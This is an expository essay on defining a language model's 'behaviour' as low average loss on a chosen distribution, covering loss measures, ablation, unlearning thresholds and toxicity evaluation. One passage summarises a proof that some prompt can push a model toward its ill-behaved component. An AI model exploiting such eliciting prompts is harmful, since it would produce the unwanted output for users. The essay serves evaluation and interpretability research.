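# Defining a model's behaviour as low loss on a chosen distribution of data

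## Loss, distributions and why "behaviour" needs a definition

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often discuss a model's "behaviours", such as copying a name from earlier in a text or writing insults, and mostly use the word in its everyday sense. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) defined it exactly in *Circuit Breaking*, a workshop paper on removing unwanted behaviours from language models. In their definition, a model has a behaviour when its average loss on a specified distribution of examples falls below a threshold. Loss is a penalty for bad prediction, so low loss means that the model performs the behaviour well. Li and colleagues needed the definition to state what removing a behaviour would mean.

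The definition of behaviour matters to two fields, mechanistic interpretability and machine unlearning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose something it has learned. Both fields make claims such as "this part of the network causes behaviour X" or "this model no longer does X", which are only as precise as the definition of X.

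### Cross-entropy

A language model is a function that takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model with a toy vocabulary of four words takes "So long and thanks for" and gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

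The cross-entropy loss on this prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If the text goes on with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08 = 2.53. How the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens makes no difference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Some authors use base 2, which gives the loss in bits, and *Some Information Theory* (McAllester, 2023) states that one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss is zero if the model gave the actual token probability 1, one nat if it gave about 0.37, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

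The loss on a longer text is the average over its tokens. Suppose the text continues "all the", and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 once "all" is in its input. The loss on "the" is 0.69 nats, and averaging it with the 0.82 nats for "all" gives (0.82 + 0.69) / 2 = 0.76 nats. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Here it is 2.1, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.1 tokens.

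At every position in this calculation, the model receives the real text so far, even where it would have written something else. Generating text is a separate procedure that chooses a token based on the model's probabilities, appends it to the input, and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin describe several ways of choosing. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and a "temperature" setting can sharpen or flatten those probabilities beforehand. The same model can therefore produce quite different text depending on the method. Under greedy decoding, the toy model always continues with "all". If an edit lowered the probability of "all" to 0.38 and raised that of "the" to 0.39, greedy decoding would always choose "the" instead, though the loss on "all" would rise only from 0.82 to 0.97 nats.

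### Distributions and datasets

An average loss is calculated over a body of text. A *distribution* is a rule for drawing examples that gives each one a probability, and a *dataset* is a finite set of examples drawn from it. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates the difference with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict which papayas taste good. Each example pairs a papaya's colour and softness (the input) with whether it is tasty (the label). The distribution covers every papaya the newcomer might come across, while the dataset contains only those the newcomer has tasted.

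A model's average loss over a distribution cannot be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from a sample. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares this to estimating the average height of a large population. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size. For an error rate, about 2,500 examples reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.01. Cross-entropy follows the same rule, but it has no upper bound, so the number of examples needed depends on how much the losses vary. If the losses on single texts have a standard deviation of one nat, 100 texts give the average to within about 0.1 nats, and 10,000 texts to within about 0.01.

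Memorisation is a worse problem than sampling noise. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also consider a predictor that memorises the papayas in its dataset and answers "not tasty" to every other one. It makes no mistakes on the sample, but in their example it is wrong half the time across the whole island. Removing a behaviour can fail in a similar way. An edited model might have very high loss on the forty offensive posts that its developers used, and the same loss as before on every other offensive post. A claim about removal is worth little if it covers only those forty posts and not the distribution they came from.

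Labels matter as much as inputs in determining which behaviour a distribution defines. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, receives sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and continues them with a two-digit number above 17. If the labels for this input are numbers above 17, low loss means that the model predicts that wars end after they begin, whereas with labels of 17 or below, low loss on the same sentences would mean that it predicts that wars end no later than they begin. The distribution therefore has to cover input-label pairs, and the average loss of a model M on such a distribution D is usually written L(M, D). Ordinary text already contains these pairs, with the text so far as the input and the next token as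 the label.

### KL divergence

The war sentences have many acceptable endings, so a model's average loss on them can't reach zero. Suppose the rule picks each label uniformly at random from the 82 numbers from 18 to 99. A model gets the lowest possible average loss, ln 82 = 4.41 nats, by giving each number a probability of 1/82. This minimum is the *entropy* of the labels, the part of the loss that comes from real unpredictability. Any loss above it is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the true distribution and the model's predictions. Cross-entropy is the sum of the two.

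The KL divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. As the *Information Theory* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* explains, it is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and depends on their order. For example, if P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the divergence of Q from P is 0.51 nats, while the divergence of P from Q is 0.37 nats.

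Interpretability researchers often use KL divergence to compare two models, or one model before and after a change. Conmy and colleagues, for instance, measure how far a network's predictions move when they disable parts of it. This comparison uses no labels, so it measures how much the predictions changed but not whether they got better or worse. An edit that shifts probability from one wrong token to another raises the KL divergence from the old predictions but leaves the loss unchanged.

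### Circuits, ablation and unlearning

A neural network can be drawn as a graph. In a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, the nodes are usually attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process each position separately. An edge means that one component's output feeds into another. A *circuit* is a subgraph that researchers think produces a behaviour. For the war sentences, Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small.

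*Ablation* is the standard way to test whether a component or an edge matters. It replaces the signal with an uninformative value and reruns the network to see what gets worse. The simplest such value is zero, but Li and colleagues point out that zero can be so unusual at some places in a network that it acts as a strong signal itself. This is a reason to use the signal's mean over the training data instead.

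*Unlearning*, in its original sense, aims to change a model so that it matches one that never saw certain data points. Li and colleagues distinguish their problem from this one because nobody can list all the training examples that taught a model to write insults.

All of this work depends on first choosing a behaviour. In the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers pick a behaviour, build a dataset that brings it out, and choose a metric for how far the model displays it. The metric varies by task, from a difference in probabilities for the war sentences to the negative log-probability of the right token elsewhere. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that different prompts or input distributions can yield different and equally valid circuits for a single task, so it is risky to speak of "the" circuit for a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani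 (2026) found that, for circuits of whole heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as ablating the circuit of another task. A drop in performance on X is thus poor evidence that the ablated part was specific to X unless someone has also measured performance outside X, which requires a definition of what counts as X.

### Two claims about toxicity

Suppose two teams each say they have removed "toxicity" from a language model. One team collected toxic posts from the internet and checked that the model now gives them low probability. The other prompted the model and checked that its responses are no longer toxic. Even if both teams measured correctly, their claims cannot be compared, because they measured different things.

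Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, took both kinds of measurement on versions of GPT-2 Medium. They computed perplexity on toxic tweets, without generating text, and they asked crowdworkers to compare 30-token continuations with those of the original model. One of their four methods was output filtering, which generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier rates least toxic. Crowdworkers rated the filtered output somewhat less toxic than the original model's. The filtered system's perplexity on toxic tweets was exactly that of the original GPT-2, because filtering doesn't change the model's probabilities. The team that reads outputs would therefore report partial removal, while the team that scores posts would report none for the same system.

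A model's loss on toxic text can also rise a lot without the model becoming less insulting. Suppose a toxic post has 20 tokens, one of them a slur to which the model gives a probability of 0.05. An edit that lowers this probability to one in a billion and leaves the other tokens' probabilities unchanged raises the average loss on the post by about 0.9 nats, which more than doubles the perplexity. The edited model may still write insults as often as before, just without that word.

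Measuring what a model writes also involves choices that can change the conclusion. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used benchmark, "toxicity probability" means the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt scores 0.5 or more on an automatic toxicity scale. This is not the probability that the model assigns to a toxic text. Five models had toxicity probabilities near or above 0.5 even on harmless prompts. If the continuations are independent, a 2.7% chance of toxicity in each is enough to produce a toxicity probability of about 0.5, so an evaluator who read only one continuation per prompt would call the same model nearly clean. *Leak@k* (2025) makes a related criticism of unlearning research, where most evaluations still use greedy decoding and so miss text that would appear under repeated sampling.

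Recent interpretability work on toxicity tends to use classifiers to judge whether text is toxic. *CausalDetox* (2026) uses Detoxify, and *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) reports the detection rates of two others. Both use perplexity only to check that the text remains fluent, which is nearly the opposite of its role in the toxic-tweet measurements. Classifier scores also become less reliable after strong detoxification. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) found that human raters then often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained.

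Scoring a fixed collection of toxic posts avoids these troubles, but someone still has to decide which posts are toxic. Xu and colleagues trace a bias in detoxified models to that decision. Datasets disproportionately often label text as toxic when it is in African-American English or mentions minority identities, and detoxification methods pick up the pattern. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. A team that uses such labels to select its toxic posts unintentionally includes some harmless speech in the behaviour it sets out to remove.

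To compare the two teams' claims, we would need to know which inputs each had in mind, which continuations counted as toxic, and how large a change counted as removal. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a team must state all of this in advance. Li and colleagues still reported both the toxicity of completions and the average loss on toxic text for their edited versions of GPT-2 Small. In one version, the completions became less toxic while the loss fell slightly.

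## The definition and what follows from it

Li and colleagues define a behaviour of a model M as a distribution D over input-label pairs on which the model has low loss, that is,

L(M, D) < K,

where K is a number that the researcher chooses. The behaviour is the distribution itself. It is not an action that the model takes or a part of the network, so two models built in entirely different ways have the same behaviour if each has a loss below K on the same D. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, D is a distribution over toxic text, and a model has the behaviour if it predicts such text well enough.

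### Three choices

Applying the definition requires choosing a distribution, a loss function and a threshold. The distribution determines the inputs and, as with the sentences about wars, which labels count as the behaviour for those inputs.

The loss function determines how much each error counts, so changing it can change which models have the behaviour. Suppose model A gives the right token a probability of 0.9 on 95 pairs out of 100 and a probability of one in a billion on the other five. Model B gives the right token 0.4 on every pair and some wrong token 0.6. A's average cross-entropy is 1.14 nats and B's is 0.92, so with K = 1 only B has the behaviour. If the loss is instead the share of pairs on which the most probable token is wrong, A's loss is 5% and B's is 100%, so with a threshold of, say, 10% only A has it. The results differ because A's five confident mistakes greatly increase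 its cross-entropy, while the error rate does not depend on confidence.

A model has the behaviour if its loss on the chosen data is below the threshold. Nothing else about the model matters, so the definition leaves out several things that people usually mean by behaviour. Li and colleagues mention lying and manipulation among the things that language models do wrong, and in ordinary speech both involve an intention. Under the definition, a model that gives high probability to false answers has the behaviour of answering falsely, whether or not anything inside the network represents those answers as false.

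The definition also does not depend on how the model produces its outputs. A model that has memorised every pair and a model that computes the labels by a general rule both have the behaviour if their losses are below K. This is an advantage for interpretability because researchers can still test the claim that a particular circuit produces the behaviour. If the definition mentioned the circuit, that claim would be true by definition.

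D also does not have to be a recognisable category. Toxic text qualifies, and so does a distribution that is half chess commentary and half recipes containing the word "butter".

### Mixtures

The loss on a distribution is an average over pairs, and averages combine in a simple way. Suppose a rule draws from D₁ with probability w and from D₂ the rest of the time. Then

L(M, wD₁ + (1 − w)D₂) = w L(M, D₁) + (1 − w) L(M, D₂).

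If the losses on D₁ and D₂ are both below K, so is every weighted average of them. A model with two behaviours therefore also has every mixture of the two, and since the weight w can be any number between 0 and 1, it has infinitely many behaviours.

The reverse inference is weaker. If the loss on a mixture is below K, the loss on at least one part must also be below K, but the loss on the other part can be far above it. The mixture's loss alone doesn't show which part is which. For example, the toy model from the previous section has a loss of 0.82 nats when "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" and 2.53 nats when it is followed by "that". If half the labels are "all" and half are "that", the loss is 1.67 nats. With K = 2, the model has the behaviour defined by this mixture but lacks the behaviour of continuing with "that".

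In general, if D₁ has a loss L₁ below K and D₂ has a loss L₂ above it, the mixture is a behaviour exactly when the share of D₁ exceeds (L₂ − K)/(L₂ − L₁). In the toy case, "all" needs a share of only 31%. Even if the model gave "that" a probability of one in a billion, a mixture with 5% of "that" would still count. So a developer who shows that a model has the behaviour of answering chemistry questions has not shown that it can answer questions about polymers. Removing a behaviour may also leave part of it intact, because an edit can push the loss on a mixture above K by ruining only the other part.

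A low average loss limits how often high losses can occur. Because no loss is below zero, pairs with a loss of 2K or more must have a total probability of less than a half, and pairs with a loss of 10K or more must have a total probability of less than a tenth.

### Single pairs

The smallest possible distribution always returns the same input x and label y. Its loss is −ln p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y after x. The loss is below K exactly when this probability is above e^(−K), which is 0.135 for K = 2. In the toy model, "all", "the" and "your" are above this cut-off and "that" is not, so the model has three single-pair behaviours on the same five words, even though it can write only one of these continuations at a time. Since the probabilities after any input add up to 1, at most seven next tokens can be above the cut-off when K = 2, and at most 148 when K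 = 5.

A model that always spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats on all data, so it has no behaviours at any lower threshold. But a trained language model makes fairly confident predictions on an enormous number of inputs, and each of these predictions counts as a behaviour, though one too minor to name.

The definition counts predicting "your" after one particular phrase as a behaviour. This seems too broad, because in ordinary usage a behaviour is a pattern that recurs across situations. The objection would be decisive if the definition were meant to discover what behaviours a model has. Nearly every model would have infinitely many, and we could not use the definition to decide whether toxicity is one behaviour or twenty.

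Li and colleagues, however, use the definition to "specify" a behaviour as a distribution: a person first chooses what to target, and the definition then determines whether a given model has that behaviour. For this purpose, it does no harm that most possible targets are pointless, though the definition doesn't help anyone judge which are worth choosing. The nameless behaviours do cause problems when a claim covers all behaviours, as in a promise that an edit will preserve everything except toxicity.

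### Expected values and the model's own predictions

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), in which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes a way to test explanations of neural networks, defines behaviour more generally. It takes a dataset and a function f that assigns a number to each example, and defines the behaviour as the average value of f over the dataset. Low loss is a special case in which the examples include labels and f runs the model and calculates its loss. But f can also be the probability that the model gives to B after a text that contains A followed by B and ends in A again.

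To explain this average, a researcher starts with a hypothesis about which parts of the network calculate which features of the input. The researcher then replaces many internal signals with signals from other inputs, choosing only replacements that would make no difference if the hypothesis were true, and recalculates the average. If the average changes a lot, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. For example, Redwood Research tested hypotheses about a small network that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced with a loss of 0.0003. The procedure doesn't require the loss to be below any threshold, because it tests explanations of where the loss comes from. It could equally be used on a network with a loss of nine nats.

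Redwood's researchers preferred to compare the average loss before and after the replacements, rather than the full distribution of outputs, because of noise. If part of what a model does is random, an explanation that matched every output would also have to account for the randomness. Even a network with random, untrained weights would then need a long explanation, despite doing nothing of interest.

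A drawback of this definition is that changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Redwood Research lists a related problem among the method's limitations. A network may have a useful shortcut and other components that suppress the shortcut where it would cause errors. On data where the shortcut works, the suppressing components only hurt performance. A hypothesis that omits them can therefore overstate how much the shortcut contributes, and seem to explain all of the performance while missing part of the network.

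Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measure loss against the original model's predictions instead of the true labels. To find out how much a component matters, they ablate it and measure the ablated model's loss this way, using the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions on language tasks. This is the larger of their two changes to the 2023 definition, whose first author was also Maximilian Li. They keep its distribution over input-label pairs, now called a "subtask", but add a condition of naturalness, which requires a subtask to be interpretable and curated by a human and would exclude the chess commentary with buttery recipes.

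Li and Janson measure loss against the original model's predictions partly because this requires far fewer examples for a stable estimate. A dataset usually contains only one continuation of each text, whereas the original model gives a probability for every token. If the original model is close to the truth, the result also approximates the loss on real labels. Li and Janson admit that this assumption can be poor. Larger models have a cross-entropy more than one nat below GPT-2's, so GPT-2's predictions must be at least that far from ideal.

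They consider the suppressing components the most important reason to score a circuit against the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. With true labels, a search for the circuit behind a subtask can return a stripped-down network that does better than the full model, because the search has removed mechanisms that hurt on this subtask and help elsewhere. No network can match the model's predictions better than the model itself, so scoring against those predictions means these mechanisms have to stay in.

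Both teams consider noise but reach different conclusions. Li and Janson describe a model that calculates a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise that changes its predictions but not its average loss. A description that omits the noise is satisfactory if we judge it against the true labels, but not if we judge it against the model's own output. The better standard depends on whether the aim is to explain how well the model performs or exactly what it does.

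Deciding whether a model has a behaviour requires measuring its loss against the labels. KL divergence from the model itself can't be used, because it is zero on every distribution, including those on which the model performs very badly.

### Given text and generated text

All of these measures score the model's predictions on text that someone else supplies, but other definitions score the text that the model writes. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) represent a behaviour such as politeness by a function B that scores every sentence from −1 to +1. The model's tendency towards the behaviour is the average of B over sentences that the model generates, either unprompted or after a particular prompt.

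Other researchers use a yes-or-no property of the output. In Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the behaviour is the event that the output has the property when the input comes from a given distribution. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the "elicitation probability" of a query as the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour. Bloom, an evaluation tool that the AI company Anthropic released in December 2025, has a language model grade transcripts and reports the share that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour. This threshold applies to each transcript, whereas K applies to an average. Bloom can also report the average presence score, which needs no threshold.

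A model can have low loss on a text and still rarely write it. Suppose a harmful answer has 12 tokens and the model's average loss on it is one nat per token, below K = 2. The probability of the whole answer is e^(−12), or about six in a million. This is only a lower limit on how often the model gives harmful answers, since thousands of rewordings may be just as harmful. Even the exact answer has a 46% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 independent queries.

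Jones and colleagues had to choose between these measurements when they studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. Calculating the probability of one fixed answer takes a single run of the model, but that probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. Repeated sampling comes closer to measuring that likelihood but takes much more compute, so they relied mostly on the measurements that needed less. Calculated probabilities can also distinguish between very rare outputs. As Wu and Hilton point out, a sample of ordinary size contains no examples of an output whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The corresponding losses are 23 and 46 nats.

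Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed that a model's loss can be a poor guide to the quality of its output. Their argument concerns images but also applies to text. Suppose a model generates each new text by using an excellent language model 1% of the time and producing random tokens otherwise. It writes gibberish in 99 texts out of 100. Yet it gives every text at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its total loss on a text is at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats higher, which is less than 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. Conversely, a model that stores a million well-written texts and outputs one at random produces flawless text but has infinite loss on almost any new text.

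A prompt brings the two measurements closer together. Each token of real text is evidence that the text came from the excellent part of the mixture, and Theis and colleagues give a formula for how the weights shift. If the excellent part's loss is one nat per token lower than the random part's, a 20-token prompt raises its weight from 1% to more than 99.9999%, so the continuation will be good.

The same shift can make bad behaviour more likely. Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. They prove that if the two parts produce reliably distinguishable text, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the ill-behaved part. This holds for any nonzero initial weight on the ill-behaved part. A definition based on generated text therefore has to specify the prompts as carefully as the loss-based definition specifies its inputs.

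### A worked comparison

The measures can disagree even on the toy model. Let D consist of the input "So long and thanks for" with the label "all", and set K = 1. Edit A moves probability to "your", mostly from "the" and a little from "all". Edit B makes the model much more confident in "all". For causal scrubbing and optimal ablation, the edited probabilities stand for the model's predictions after internal signals are replaced.

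| | Original | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "all", "the", "your", "that" | 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.40, 0.05, 0.47, 0.08 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Loss on D in nats (behaviour if below 1) | 0.82 (yes) | 0.92 (yes) | 0.11 (yes) |
| Causal scrubbing: change in average loss | – | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Optimal ablation's measure: KL divergence from the original predictions | – | 0.49 | 0.66 |
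| Writes "all" under greedy decoding | always | never | always |
| Writes "all" under random sampling | 44% | 40% | 90% |

After edit A, the model still has the behaviour by the loss-based definition. The change in loss, which causal scrubbing measures, is small. The KL divergence is five times as large because most of the shift in probability was between two tokens other than the label. Someone who reads the greedy output would conclude that the behaviour was gone.

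Edit B lowers the model's loss on D and improves the text it generates. But its KL divergence is higher than edit A's, so a researcher who used KL divergence to measure damage would rank edit B as the worse of the two.

Whether edit A removes the behaviour under the loss-based definition also depends on the value of K, which nobody has justified. If K were 0.9 instead of 1, the original model would still have the behaviour and edit A would have removed it.

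## Choosing the threshold

Li and colleagues ask only that K be "appropriate". No single value suits every distribution, because the lowest loss a model can reach and the loss from pure guessing both depend on the labels.

### The entropy floor

The split of cross-entropy into entropy and KL divergence also works for distributions with many inputs. If X is the input and Y the label, then

L(M, D) = H(Y | X) + KL,

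where H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the label once the input is known, and KL is the average divergence of the model's predictions from the true label probabilities. The first term is the *entropy floor*. It is the same for every model, so a model has the behaviour exactly when its KL divergence is below K − H(Y | X). A fixed K therefore allows a lot of error on some distributions and none on others.

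If the threshold K is 1 nat and the labels are fair coin flips, a model that gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. It therefore counts as having the behaviour of predicting coin flips, although no model can predict them better than chance. A model that wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.83 also qualifies, with a loss of 0.98 nats.

If the inputs are questions with four options, one of them right, a model that guesses uniformly has a loss of ln 4 = 1.386 nats. This is above the threshold K = 1, so the model lacks the behaviour. To get below 1 nat, a model that is equally confident on every question must give the right option a probability above 0.37. On these questions, K = 1 does separate some knowledge from none, though it doesn't require much knowledge.

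For the sentences about wars, however, K = 1 is too strict. The lowest achievable loss on them is 4.41 nats, so no model can have the behaviour, even one whose predictions match the true probabilities exactly.

Subtracting one model's loss from another's on the same distribution cancels the floor. Researchers can therefore rank models without knowing the floor's value, but they can't set a sensible threshold from the difference alone.

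### Ways to set K

A researcher can tie K to a reference point instead of picking a number. Suppose the original model has a loss of 0.30 on the four-way questions and 4.45 on the war sentences, while a model trained without the relevant data has losses of 1.10 and 4.55. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 1.39 nats on the questions and ln 100 = 4.61 nats on the war sentences, since there are 100 two-digit endings from 00 to 99.

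| Rule for K | K on the questions | K on the war sentences | Who has the behaviour on the war sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 1 nat | 1.00 | 1.00 | No possible model |
| Entropy floor plus 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.91 | The original and a uniform guesser |
| Uniform guessing minus 0.5 | 0.89 | 4.11 | No possible model |
| Halfway from the floor to uniform guessing | 0.69 | 4.51 | The original but not a uniform guesser |
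| 1.5 times the original's loss | 0.45 | 6.68 | The original and a uniform guesser |
| Loss of the model trained without the data | 1.10 | 4.55 | The original but not a uniform guesser |

All six rules give the expected verdicts on the questions, but only two do on the war sentences. On those sentences, the losses for perfect prediction and uniform guessing differ by only 0.2 nats, so a margin of half a nat in either direction extends beyond that range.

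A fixed threshold is hard to apply across models because their losses often aren't comparable, even on the same text, when they split it into tokens differently. If two models each give a word a probability of 0.05, one that treats the word as a single token has a loss of 3.0 nats per token, while one that splits it into three tokens has a loss of 1.0 nat per token. With K = 2, only the second model has the behaviour. Li and colleagues used a cut-off of 5 nats to pick out toxic texts that GPT-2 predicts well, but that cut-off is meaningful only for GPT-2's tokens.

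A fixed threshold is easier to defend if something else changes at that loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports such changes, and defines an ability as emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. According to a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), scores on four benchmarks of exam questions and school mathematics stayed near random guessing until pre-training loss fell below a critical value, then rose sharply, often regardless of model size. This is evidence for a threshold in the loss on general text, found by measuring performance on a different distribution. It doesn't show where K should be for the exam questions themselves.

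Adding a margin to the entropy floor presupposes that someone knows the floor. For synthetic data the researcher chose the label probabilities and can calculate it, but nobody knows the entropy of ordinary text. Every model's loss is an upper bound on it, so the best available model gives a rough ceiling. Another estimate comes from the way loss falls as models grow. *Understanding Emergent Abilities* uses a known formula in which loss is a power law plus a constant,

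L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is the model's size, the amount of training data is fixed, and N₀, α and L∞ come from fitting the curve. The constant L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes. It includes the effect of limited training data, so it too is likely to be above the true floor. The formula also gives the price of a strict threshold. To get below K, a model must be larger than N₀(K − L∞)^(−1/α). If α were 0.5, halving the distance between K and L∞ would require a model four times as large, and no size is enough once K is below L∞.

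Measuring loss relative to an uninformed predictor requires deciding what counts as uninformed. On the four-way questions, a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over the four options has a loss of 1.39 nats, while one that spreads it evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. *BLADE* (2026), a method for unlearning in language models, uses the whole vocabulary. It treats a token as sufficiently forgotten once the entropy of the model's predictions reaches a chosen fraction of the maximum, which is ln V for a vocabulary of V tokens. The maximum is 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000, so using a fraction lets the same setting serve both. But entropy measures how spread out the predictions are, which is different from loss. A model that confidently predicts a wrong token has high loss and low entropy, so it would fail *BLADE*'s test but pass Li and colleagues'.

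A multiple of the original model's loss is the easiest threshold to obtain, but it guarantees that the original model counts as having the behaviour, which is what the threshold should test. It also doesn't account for how much of the loss is unavoidable. On the war sentences, almost all of the original's 4.45 nats is unavoidable, so a threshold of 1.5 times that loss is far above the loss from uniform guessing. When the original loss is close to zero, the threshold is too strict. Redwood Research's bracket classifier has a loss of 0.0003, and a model with double that loss would still be nearly perfect.

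### Models that never saw the data

The last rule in the table comes from unlearning research, where the standard reference is a model retrained without the forgotten data. Such a model often still performs well above chance on that data. In one experiment in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026), an image classifier got 99.96% of its training images right. After retraining without a random 1% of them, it still got 58.5% of the missing images right, about the same as its 59.5% on test images. A K based on uniform guessing would have required removing knowledge that the classifier would have had even without training on those images.

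Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for substitutes. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) takes the reference error from held-out examples of the same kind as the forgotten ones. The method saves a copy of the model after every pass of unlearning, measures the final copy's error on the held-out examples, and goes back to the copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that value. For language models, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) counts a passage as forgotten when two measures of memorisation fall below their values on unseen validation text. One measure is how often the model's continuations share ten-token sequences with the passage, and the other is the share of the passage's tokens that the model ranks as most likely. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the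 same two measures to decide when to stop, but compares them with the initial model's averages over all samples, a more lenient standard if those samples include memorised text.

Unseen text is a good reference for memorised passages but not for general abilities. A model that has learned to write insults also predicts insults it never saw, so its loss on them would be about the same as on familiar ones. If K were set from that loss, there would seem to be nothing to remove. Retraining without the relevant text would give the right reference, but nobody can list all of that text.

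How hard a threshold is to reach also depends on whether a model without the knowledge already exists. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) analyses a criterion that requires a model's score on the target knowledge to be at or below a threshold. If the score is the average log-likelihood of reference answers, this sets a lower limit on loss. When the knowledge came from fine-tuning, the model from before fine-tuning already meets the criterion without losing anything else. When the knowledge came from pre-training, the paper proves, under certain assumptions, that any nearby model that meets the threshold must lose some other knowledge. Success at a given K on facts that researchers planted by fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model can meet the same K for knowledge from pre-training without losing too much other knowledge.

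### Percentage of loss recovered

The halfway rule worked on both distributions because it measures loss as a share of the distance between two reference points. Interpretability researchers often report results this way. For causal scrubbing, Redwood Research defined the percentage of loss recovered as

100 × (E_scrubbed − E_shuffled) / (E_model − E_shuffled).

E_model is the original network's loss, and E_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements that the hypothesis allows. E_shuffled is the loss when each of the network's outputs is scored against the label of a randomly chosen example. The percentage recovered is 100% if the replacements leave the loss unchanged and 0% if they raise it as much as shuffling does. Requiring p% recovery means setting the threshold K at p% of the way from E_shuffled to E_model.

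Redwood chose the shuffled baseline because it wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. Someone with no explanation could propose that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs, and shuffling the labels tests that proposal. But a confident network has a much higher loss on shuffled labels than a predictor that gives uncertain probabilities. On the strings of brackets, the shuffled outputs were right 61% of the time and had a loss of 4.30 nats. Nearly all of this loss came from the other 39%, at an average of about 11 nats per mistake.

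Balanced strings made up 26% of the dataset. A predictor that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 therefore has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573 nats.

Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about the network had a loss of 1.22, more than twice that of the constant guess. The formula gives the hypothesis a score of (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) = 71.6%, while the constant guess would have scored 87%. One of the researchers pointed out the higher loss in a comment, which gives the hypothesis's score once as 80% and once as 72%. The correct figure is 72%.

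The table compares the results under Redwood's baseline with what they would have been with the constant guess as the baseline. In the three-head hypothesis, which is earlier and less detailed, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has as many opening as closing brackets, and a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens.

| | Loss in nats | Recovered, shuffled baseline | Recovered, constant-guess baseline |
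|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three-head hypothesis | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 0% |
| Most detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | −651% |

The order is the same in both columns, so either percentage can rank hypotheses. But with the shuffled baseline, a threshold of "80% recovered" sets K at 0.86 nats, and a constant guess would pass.

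The researcher who raised the problem still thought the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network was as confident as the original, so its mistakes added a lot to the loss, and simply rescaling its outputs would probably bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures support this view, since the scrubbed network classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. Tao Lin, another author, replied that the team shouldn't expect anyone else to care about results worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification. One of the method's authors later commented that they had made a substantial mistake in thinking they knew what "loss explained" meant.

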